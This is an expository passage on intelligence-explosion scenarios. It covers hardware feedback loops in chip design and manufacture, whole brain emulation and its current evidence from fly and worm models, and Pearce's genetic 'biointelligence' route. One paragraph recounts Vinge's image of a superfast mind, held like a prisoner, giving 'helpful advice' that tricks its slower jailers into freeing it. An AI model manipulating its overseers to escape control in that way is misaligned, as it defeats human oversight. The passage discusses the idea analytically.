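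OpenAI's tests included finding the cause of a failed experiment, writing a small program that runs faster on a company chip, and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. Each task has an answer that a computer or an engineer can check. METR's index also favors tasks of this kind, and AI may itself be improving faster at them than at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics than in all abilities at once. A system that kept improving only at such tasks could speed up its own development without becoming much better at politics, business or laboratory biology. It would become a superintelligence in the full sense only if it also found methods that let machines learn skills that are harder to test.

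## AI that speeds up chip design and production

The number and speed of an AI laboratory's chips limit what it can run, however much it improves its software. AI systems that designed better chips, or built more of them, would raise that limit. The laboratory could then run more AI researchers, or run them faster, and they could design the next chips sooner. Two writers worked out the arithmetic of this hardware loop long before any AI could have taken part in it.

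### The speed explosion

The best-known version is only a few lines long. Yudkowsky (1996) sent it to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. Computing power, he wrote, doubles every two years. Once computers can do research as well as people, it will double every two years of the computers' own time. Researchers who run twice as fast finish two years of work in one calendar year, so the second doubling takes a year, the third takes six months, and so on:

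2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The doublings never end, but the time they take adds up to four years. On these assumptions, computing power would become infinite four years after computers reached human ability.

Hanson suggested that getting smarter might become so much harder that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that the machines need not get smarter at all, because "Recursive Moore's Law" would be enough. By this he meant the regular doubling of computing power, with each doubling speeding up the next.

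The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already reached a similar infinity. Chalmers credits him with the speed explosion, but the researchers in Solomonoff's model don't run any faster. They become cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the world's human computer scientists counting as 1, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there were as many AI researchers as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, and the halving time would keep shrinking after that.

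If each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the human community at the starting price, c became infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5 years. Cutting the spending to a hundredth therefore made the time less than five times as long.

Solomonoff warned that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped applying. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since they had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

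### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The day after Yudkowsky's post, Hanson (1996) raised two objections on the same list. He wrote that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed argument that a doubling would take two years of the computers' own time. Another member of the list replied to the first objection that the argument starts from computers that already match people, so from then on it needs only extra speed.

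The second objection is harder to answer, because past doublings did not come from a fixed number of designers working at a fixed speed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. The designers also had better computers each year. Hanson was therefore right to doubt that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

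Correcting for this lengthens Yudkowsky's total only from 4 years to about 4.7. An 18-fold rise in investment is a little over four doublings, and a millionfold rise in computing power is about 20, so each doubling of investment went with nearly five doublings of computing power. (The article calls this a fivefold increase, but its own figures imply much more.) In the growth model, r would then be nearly 5, and each doubling would take a little under 60% as long as the one before, compared with 50% in Yudkowsky's version.

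Manufacturing makes a much bigger difference. Yudkowsky's series assumes that the whole two years is thinking time, which shrinks as the thinkers speed up. But someone also has to make the new chips, and a factory doesn't run faster because its designers do. Suppose that the first doubling takes 18 months of design, which speeds up with the chips, and six months of manufacturing, which does not:

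| Doubling of speed | Design only | Design and manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| All of the first ten (about a thousandfold) | 4 years | 8 years |

In the right-hand column, every doubling takes at least six months, so speed never becomes infinite. It settles into steady exponential growth of roughly fourfold a year, which would still be very fast. To grow faster than that, the machines would have to speed up the factories too.

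A faster processor also doesn't guarantee a faster mind. Leitl (1996), writing on the same list, complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. A processor that spends most of its time waiting for data gains little from running twice as fast. Leitl also thought that chips were already close to the limits of printing circuits on silicon. He was too pessimistic, since engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for many years, but the doubling can continue only as long as every such forecast turns out to be wrong.

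Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinity, because energy is finite. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines, and he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits on speed or intelligence. By the time Chalmers wrote, Yudkowsky had marked his 1996 essay on the subject as obsolete and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

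### Faster thinking and better thinking

Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent, since either could happen without the other. A laboratory might keep finding better ways for AI to think while using the same chips. Or a mind might run on ever faster chips but think no better in an hour of its own time than it did at the beginning.

Chalmers thinks gains in speed and intelligence would work particularly well together. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four years, the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If the intelligence gain halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started, but speed would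 keep rising. Chalmers argues that even with such diminishing returns, a large increase in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge illustrated how powerful speed alone could be. He described a prisoner locked in a house who can send messages to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He guessed that a "weakly superhuman" mind, one that is superhuman only in speed, would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that rate a few weeks contain tens of thousands of years of thought.

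Vinge used the example of a dog's mind run at high speed to show the limits of speed alone. He added that the dog might do better if its mind were cleverly rewired first, but that would change the quality of its thinking. He thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined weak superhumanity, and that people should think more about the strong kind.

The dog example is less discouraging for chip design than it looks, because people, unlike dogs, can already improve chips. They took chips through about 20 doublings in the 40 years to 2011. Designers with ordinary human minds could presumably manage several more by similar methods, and faster minds could manage them sooner. The example would apply if progress came to depend on an idea that no human-level mind would ever have, however long it worked.

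Progress can also accelerate without faster minds. A participant in an online debate about Vinge's essay, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster. Larger populations and accumulated knowledge presumably explain much of that, and cheaper chips would add to both by allowing more AI researchers to run. Solomonoff suspected that one large machine would achieve more than many separate researchers with the same total computing power, because its parts could share ideas directly, while human scientists have to put theirs into words first.

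### Three loops and three explosions

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, in software, chip design and chip manufacture. Neither Yudkowsky nor Solomonoff separated chip design from manufacture.

In the familiar software loop, AI improves the software behind the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print circuits on silicon. Existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories and do the work those factories depend on, such as mining and transport.

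Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that uses it. For each loop they estimate how likely it is that progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over all the work, and how much effective compute could grow before it neared physical limits:

| Loop | What AI must take over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
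|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research and design in the chip industry | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | All work, physical and mental, in building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

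Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then define three types of explosion by the loops each one needs. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip-technology loop, but people can still build the factories. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops. They estimate the chance of acceleration at 50% for the first type, 75% for the second and 90% for the third. They call these figures very rough, and the figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

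The estimated limit for software is much less secure than the one for chip technology. Chips of the present kind are expected to bring perhaps a hundredfold gain, and the total could reach a millionfold as chips approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on how little energy ordinary computation can use. The software estimate assumes that the first AI as able as the best people might need about 100,000 times as much computing power to train as a human brain uses to learn. It also relies on a guess that software could go on to become ten million times more efficient than the brain, a number that no known law of physics sets.

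A millionfold gain in chips is about 20 doublings. With the manufacturing time in the earlier table, these would take 13 years rather than four. They would also be gains in energy efficiency, so a laboratory could run more AI researchers on the same power, but each one wouldn't necessarily think faster. In that respect the chip technology loop resembles Solomonoff's model more than Yudkowsky's.

Even very large gains in computing power may produce only fairly modest gains in ability. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that, if recent trends hold, the whole millionfold gain would equal about two jumps as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. They equate the trillionfold gain in software with about four.

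### Whether hardware progress would accelerate

The software and chip loops can accelerate progress together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so doublings in one add to doublings in the other. Suppose doubling all past research gives 0.6 of a doubling in software and 0.6 of a doubling in chips. Progress would slow down with either loop alone, but together they give 1.2 doublings, so it speeds up. A low value of r for software would therefore not rule out an intelligence explosion.

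Past returns to research seem to have been higher for chips than for software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that each doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. But those inputs included laboratories, machines and test production as well as thinking, and at first AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking and physical work each counted for half of the research effort, doubling the thinking alone would give about 2.5 doublings of chip performance, which is still enough for progress to accelerate. The feedback loop would start to slow only if thinking counted for less than a fifth of the effort.

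That calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up, at least partly, for fewer experiments. But a new material may need months of factory trials, and even a million AI engineers could not find out whether it lasts without running them. If such trials limit the speed of progress, the returns to extra thinking would soon fall towards zero, however good returns have been since 1971. The 65% estimate is well short of certainty partly because increasing thinking alone is different from increasing all inputs, and partly because returns should fall as chips approach their limits.

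In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, which gives steady exponential growth. If the robots also improve their own designs, growth speeds up. Scarce minerals could slow it, since each additional tonne might take more effort to extract, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reply that innovation has historically more than made up for such scarcity. The hard part is getting robots that can do all of the work, because if even one essential stage still needed human workers, the number of trained people would limit the rest.

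### How long factories would take

A better chip design has little effect until factories have made many of the new chips. The current boom in production shortens this delay. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, so each year's output is about as large as all previous output combined. If next year's chips were twice as good, total computing power would triple during the year instead of doubling. If production were flat, the same design would take years to have that effect.

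The delay also depends on who makes the improvement. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away. When ASML improves its printing machines, someone has to build the new machines and install them in factories before they can make chips. Research on basic materials can take even longer to reach a product. Building more factories takes years, and the additional chips need electricity, so a chip production loop would eventually have to expand the power supply too.

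A weaker loop already exists, driven by revenue. AI companies sell the use of their chips, spend the income on more chips, and have more computing power to sell the next year. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies increase their computing power about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue about four- to fivefold. It also estimates that a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and could earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a human professional. Companies would then have good reason to spend trillions of dollars on chip production.

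Growth in chip production is not yet evidence that AI is speeding up hardware progress, because it comes mostly from people and money moving into the industry from elsewhere. That inflow can't continue indefinitely. If revenue grew fourfold every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after five years, and customers could not pay for that unless the whole economy also grew very quickly. Once the inflow ended, chip production could grow only about as fast as the economy that supplied it.

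Cheap robots might raise that speed. 80,000 Hours cites a model from Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make total output grow by 30% a year. Output would then double in a little over two and a half years, which is very fast for an economy but slower than the present growth in AI chips. A full-stack explosion could therefore begin with slower growth in chip production, even if growth picked up again later as robots improved their own factories.

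Nobody knows how far the delays could shrink. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, within days. They think effective compute could conceivably come to double every day, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. They concede that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs. Flies also eat food produced by other organisms, whereas a self-copying chip industry would have to supply its own materials and power.

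### Why software would probably come first

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, inside companies that can record how their employees work and train AI on the records. Software improvements also take effect after only a short delay, which gives a laboratory that wants faster progress a reason to begin there.

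Chip research is harder for AI to learn than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to junior ones at companies outside the AI industry, so there is less material to train on. The tasks vary more, and testing a result often takes a physical experiment. Factory work also requires robotics, where AI has improved relatively slowly. Even if AI mastered software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could repeat several times before the first new chips arrived.

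What happens next depends on how far software alone can go. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three possible outcomes:

- **Gradual.** Neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes very fast.
- **Bumpy.** Software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows. Chips and factories take over later, slowly at first.
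- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so the hardware loops start quickly.

Other researchers disagree about much the same question. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect software to matter most, often computer scientists or philosophers, predict an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months. Those who expect chips and robots to matter most, often economists, predict a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. In the slower case, a pause in software progress would not mean the process had ended, because construction might be catching up.

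### Who would control each explosion

Whoever owned the most chips and had the best algorithms would control a software explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think it would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and leading developers. If it went far enough, one company could get far ahead of its rivals without building anything they could see.

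An AI-technology explosion would give other countries more influence than one driven by software alone. A laboratory can keep an algorithm secret, but chip research and manufacturing depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An American laboratory could not keep improving its chips without them, and it could not easily reproduce ASML's entire supply chain. An explosion of this kind would be much closer to the economy of interdependent firms that Hanson described in his debate with Yudkowsky.

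A full-stack explosion would spread control most widely, because it would also need mines, power plants, construction firms and robot factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think this would favour countries able and willing to expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. They add that authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democracies, since they could approve construction with fewer obstacles. Power might then be spread more widely among countries but still be held by very few people within each.

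The order of the loops also affects how much influence chip suppliers would have. In the gradual case, suppliers and governments would have years to bargain over who received the new chips. In the rapid case, the company that led in software would begin the hardware stage owning AI systems that were by far the best engineers in the world. It would still need TSMC's factories at first, but it might soon be able to design replacements for them, and suppliers would keep their influence only until those replacements were built.

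## Copying human brains into computers

AI researchers have to work out how to make a machine think. Whole brain emulation would avoid that problem by copying a particular brain that already thinks. If it worked, the first result would be a human mind no smarter than the original. Emulation could therefore start an intelligence explosion only through what people did with the copy or what the copy did itself.

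*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the standard roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. It defines a simulation as matching only a system's outward results, and an emulation as producing those results through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

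### From a brain to a program

Making an emulation would take six steps:

1. **Preserve the brain.** Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the brain.
2. **Scan it.** Microscopes photograph the slices in enough detail to show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.
3. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is a connectome.
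4. **Infer how the parts behave.** Researchers estimate how easily each neuron fires, how strong each synapse is, and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.
5. **Simulate the result.** A computer updates every part from moment to moment. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings, so that it has something to sense and a way to act.
6. **Check it against the original.** Researchers compare the model with recordings from the living brain and with the person's or animal's behaviour.

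Researchers have to make the recordings for the last step before the first step, while the brain is alive. These recordings also help with the fourth step, because a photograph of a synapse shows little of the chemistry that sets its strength.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that nobody would need to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence in order to copy it. A complete list of its parts and the rules for how they affect each other would be enough, just as an engineer can run an old program on a new computer by imitating the old processor, without knowing what the program does. This is the main attraction of emulation, but it makes a later explosion harder, because a team that had copied a mind without understanding it would not know what to change to make it smarter.

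### How much detail a copy needs

The roadmap lists 11 levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. These are the levels most relevant to the argument, with the computing power that a human brain would need at each one:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 |
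| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, voltages and currents | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each part of a cell | 10^25 |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position of each molecule | 10^43 |

Most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. The level needed depends on where the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level below which the details stop mattering. In a digital computer, small variations in voltage don't change the result of a calculation, so an emulator can ignore them. In a turbulent fluid, small movements affect large ones, so a model that leaves them out soon becomes inaccurate. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would fail if the brain has no scale separation.

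The level also determines how many copies a computer could run. Level 6 takes ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so a data centre that could run ten million people at level 4 could run only one at level 6. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take more than 45 years to increase ten-million-fold.

Recent estimates for simple models are close to the roadmap's figure for level 4. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons, which suggests about 10^17. They note that a single modern chip is fast enough for the mouse but has less than a third of the memory needed. For large brains, storing the model and moving signals between chips are now harder than the arithmetic.

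### From an ordinary mind to an explosion

Chalmers doubted that better scanning alone could lead to an explosion. But once a mind is stored as a computer file, whoever owns the file can do several things with it that nobody can do with a brain.

The simplest way to get more work from an emulated brain is to run more copies of it. Each human engineer takes about 20 years to raise and educate. An employer could train one emulated engineer for ten years and then copy the trained version a thousand times. The employer could also choose the most able people to scan, and keep copying whichever trained versions did the best work. With enough computing power, the copies could run faster than a living brain.

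None of this makes any single mind better than the best human mind, but it could still set off a runaway if the copies worked on improving emulation itself. Suppose they found that leaving some chemical detail out of the model did no harm and halved the computing power each copy needed. The same computers could then run twice as many researchers to look for further savings. As in the growth model from the first section, progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to this research, were above 1. The copies could also design better chips, which would add the hardware loop.

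To get smarter minds, someone would have to edit the copies. A researcher might change how readily synapses strengthen, test the altered copy on difficult problems, and go back to the saved version if it did worse. Thousands of these trials could run at once. Natural selection also improved brains by trial and error, with no understanding of how they work, but each trial took an animal's lifetime. Most changes to a working brain would probably do harm, and nobody knows how much small changes could improve a human brain. But if an edited copy were better at finding edits, emulation would have the kind of loop that Good described for machines.

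### A worked example

A project that scanned 100 of the best researchers in brain emulation and ran ten copies of each at ten times human speed would have 1,000 workers doing 10,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world now work directly on brain emulation, so the project would have more than 20 times as much labour as the whole field.

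That figure leaves out several things, the first of which is the computing power needed to run the copies. Together they need 10,000 times as much as one copy at normal speed, or 10^22 operations per second at level 4. With the same computing power, the project could run 10,000 copies at normal speed or 100 at a hundred times normal speed.

It also leaves out experiments. If a research project used to take six months of thinking and six months of laboratory work on living tissue, copies at ten times human speed would finish the thinking in about 18 days. The laboratory work would still take six months, so the whole project would take 6.6 months instead of 12, which is less than twice as fast. The copies could run more projects at once, but only if they had more laboratories. Research on making emulations cheaper to run would face much less of this delay, because most of it could happen inside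 computers.

Ten copies of one researcher would be less useful than ten different researchers. The copies would have the same training and favour the same ideas, at least at first, so much of their work would overlap. They would also still have human needs. A copy running at ten times human speed that stayed awake through a three-month experiment would experience two and a half years of waiting, so the project would have to pause it or find it other work.

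### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky that a single project would not outgrow the world, has written the most detailed account of what emulation would do to an economy. He began with a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" means an emulated person.

In Hanson's account, employers copy the most productive ems until an extra copy earns only about as much as it costs to run. Wages fall to that level, which is far below what a living person needs. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people, and a typical one runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Many exist for only a few hours, to finish a task that another copy of the same person would otherwise have done. Ordinary people can't compete for jobs, so they live on their investments, if they have any. The economy doubles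 every month or so, compared with about every 15 years recently.

Hanson expects such fast growth mainly because workers, unlike machines, can't be made quickly. An economy that doubles its machines without doubling its workers soon has machines standing idle. If factories could produce workers as well, the economy could grow as fast as its factories could copy themselves. Hanson also argues from history, estimating that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another such jump in the growth rate would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. The economic argument is much stronger than the historical one, which extrapolates from only two earlier jumps.

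Hanson doesn't expect the ems to be much smarter than people, because he thinks brains are too tangled for anyone to edit very effectively. He is therefore describing something closer to a speed and population explosion than to an intelligence explosion. He thinks it would last perhaps a year or two by the calendar, before some further change that he doesn't try to predict.

The weakest part of Hanson's case is the assumption that emulation will arrive while AI still can't do most jobs. When he wrote the book, he thought AI built by other means was progressing so slowly that it might take centuries, which now looks very unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI in mental work. One reason to agree is that an emulation has to reproduce everything neurons do, whether or not it helps with the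 task. However, Hanson's argument about growth would apply to any worker that a factory could copy, including an AI system.

### Maps and models of small brains

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to the synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | The whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different worms |
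| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain, and in a male the nerve cord as well |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but as Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sceptics ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. One of the best models, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the 300 neurons and makes a simulated worm crawl towards food in a realistic zigzag, but it can't reproduce most of what a worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues reply that for decades researchers had the wiring map but could not record many neurons at once, or switch on single neurons to see what happened. That explains much of the delay, but it also shows that researchers could do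 little with the map alone.

Flies have given better results. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain that had taken 33 person-years of manual correction. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. They adjusted only one number, which scaled all the connections together. Of the 164 predictions they made with the model, mainly about the circuits for feeding and cleaning the antennae, 91% agreed with experiments on real flies.

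This is strong evidence that a fly's wiring largely determines some of its reflexes. But unlike in a living brain, every neuron in the model stays silent until someone stimulates it, and the model can't learn. Mineault (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026) also notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the brain does, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. The same method might therefore work much less well for a human brain.

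### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company had connected Shiu's model to a virtual fly body, which walked, groomed itself and looked for food. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon published the code for the brain model but had not released the connection between brain and body, which was the new part. Eon's next goal was a mouse brain within two years.

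Neuroscientists were unconvinced. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) quotes Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal, who said that Eon's blog post was not enough to support its claims, and Alexander Bates of Harvard, who had expected a detailed account of the method. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi*, the neuroscientist Dan Turner-Evans and his team pointed out that the result rested on the FlyWire data published in 2024. The newspaper also cites unnamed experts who objected that Eon had run a static map of a brain with a physics engine and not uploaded a fly's personality or thoughts.

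Andregg also claimed a behavioural accuracy of 91%. Shiu and colleagues reported the same score, but for predictions about neural circuits in a model without a body. If Eon took its figure from that work, the figure is not evidence of how well the virtual fly behaves.

More simulated flies followed in the autumn, after scientists released a map called MaleCNS. It covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). It includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, which makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to simulated legs. Programmers soon had simulations based on the map playing video games. Mineault states that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in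 the title of his article had been trained on one piece of music, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other pieces. Some projects added so much trainable software to the map that the map hardly mattered.

A company could help settle such claims by scrambling the connections in its model, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the virtual fly still walked and groomed. If it did, those abilities came from the added software. Even if scrambling stopped them, the model would not be a copy of one particular fly. Nobody recorded the activity of the FlyWire fly's brain before cutting it up, so the model can only be compared with other flies.

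### What a mouse or a human would take

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that in 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. The most recent large model from his Blue Brain Project contains 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, and most of their connections were estimated by software from the distances between cells.

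Estimates for very small brains are more cautious and more credible. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could plausibly arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The main expense in mapping a mouse brain has been correcting the map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust of $200–300 million for imaging a whole mouse brain and $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The work might take up to 17 years. Newer AI tools make far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that in samples of about a cubic millimetre, checking now costs roughly as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to about half a billion dollars. Current projects aim to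 map only ten cubic millimetres, about 2–3% of the brain, so Eon's two-year target for a whole mouse brain looks unrealistic.

Scanning a human brain is a much larger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that doing it within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. A cheaper method swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that scanning a human brain this way would take one microscope about 900,000 years at present speeds, or about 16,000 years with faster existing optics. With the faster optics, 1,600 microscopes would take ten years, and at $175,000–250,000 each they would cost $280–400 million. But those optics don't yet resolve enough detail, and the price leaves out staff, checking, and storage for more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes)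 of images.

Several groups have run simulations as large as a human brain. A Chinese team, Lu and colleagues, simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The team was testing whether computers can handle a simulation that large. They had no map of individual connections, so they generated them from brain scans that average over many thousands of cells, and the result isn't a copy of any person's brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. To run ten times faster than a real brain, as in the worked example, it would have to speed up by a factor of roughly 650 to 1,200.

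### Whether wiring fixes function

Even with a perfect map, the model might not work. According to Mineault, a connectome leaves out details such as the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. In worms, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

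Recording a brain's activity doesn't fully solve the problem either, because many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce the same activity. A model may therefore match every recording and still behave wrongly in a new situation. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to collect data on wiring, molecules, activity and the effects of switching neurons on and off, all at once, in worms, flies and fish. They hope to use these data to learn rules for working out how a synapse behaves from how it looks. Researchers could then apply the rules to a human brain, where recording every neuron is probably impossible. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned in a fish would hold in a person.

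If this objection is right, it would prevent an explosion among emulations, because a model with the wrong synapse strengths might not think at all. However, the copies would not need to be quite as accurate for an explosion as for someone who hopes to live on as an upload. A copy that had lost half its childhood memories would be a bad outcome for that person, but it could still do research. It would also have to learn, so the model would need the rules by which synapses change over days and years, as well as a correct snapshot. Those rules are among the least understood aspects of the brain.

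### Whether a copy would be conscious

Andregg said he thinks his company's virtual fly is conscious in a limited way, but Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious. Neither can point to a test that would settle the question, and they would have the same problem with an emulated person who claimed to have feelings.

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that a good emulation would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that they feel pain and see colours. If the final brain is not conscious, consciousness either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron or faded away without the person noticing. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. The philosopher John Searle objected that a model of a thing lacks the thing's physical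 powers. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation does give a real answer, so the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like the storm or the calculation. Neuroscience hasn't settled that.

An intelligence explosion would not depend on whether an emulation has experiences or is the same person as the original. A copy without any inner life could still design a cheaper emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom treat both questions as separate from whether an emulation can do a human job. They think building one that can do the job needs no strong assumptions about the nature of mind.

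Beliefs about consciousness could still make a large practical difference. If the copies are conscious, switching off a thousand of them after an afternoon's work might amount to a thousand deaths, and editing them by trial and error would mean experimenting on people who might suffer badly. A government that took this view might ban both. Without editing, emulations could become faster, cheaper and more numerous, but they would probably stay about as intelligent as the people they were copied from.

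## Enhancing human brains through genetics and drugs

People could try to improve living brains by choosing or altering genes before birth, altering genes in adults, or taking drugs. They wouldn't first have to scan or simulate a brain. Researchers could edit an emulated brain by trial and error because they could return to a saved copy, but mistakes in a living brain would be much harder to undo. Any of these methods would start an intelligence explosion only if the people it made smarter went on to find better enhancements, faster each time.

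### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The fullest argument that they would do so comes from Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He doesn't expect a runaway from parents choosing or editing their children's genes. He thinks that would make people smarter and happier, but only over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". In his account, the fast process is adults rewriting their own genes:

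1. A person uses narrow AI, meaning software built for one kind of task, to predict what a change to their genes would do.
2. They adjust the change and run the simulation again until the prediction looks good.
3. They insert the new genes into their own cells, including cells in the brain.
4. If the change makes them smarter, they can design the next one better.

Pearce thinks these "biohackers" would begin with single genes and eventually rewrite hundreds. They would also use stem cells to grow new neurons, and might reshape the skull to make room for a larger brain. Most of them wouldn't need to understand DNA in detail, because software would handle the details. He expects this to happen later this century, with biohackers using AI as a tool and partly merging with it through brain implants.

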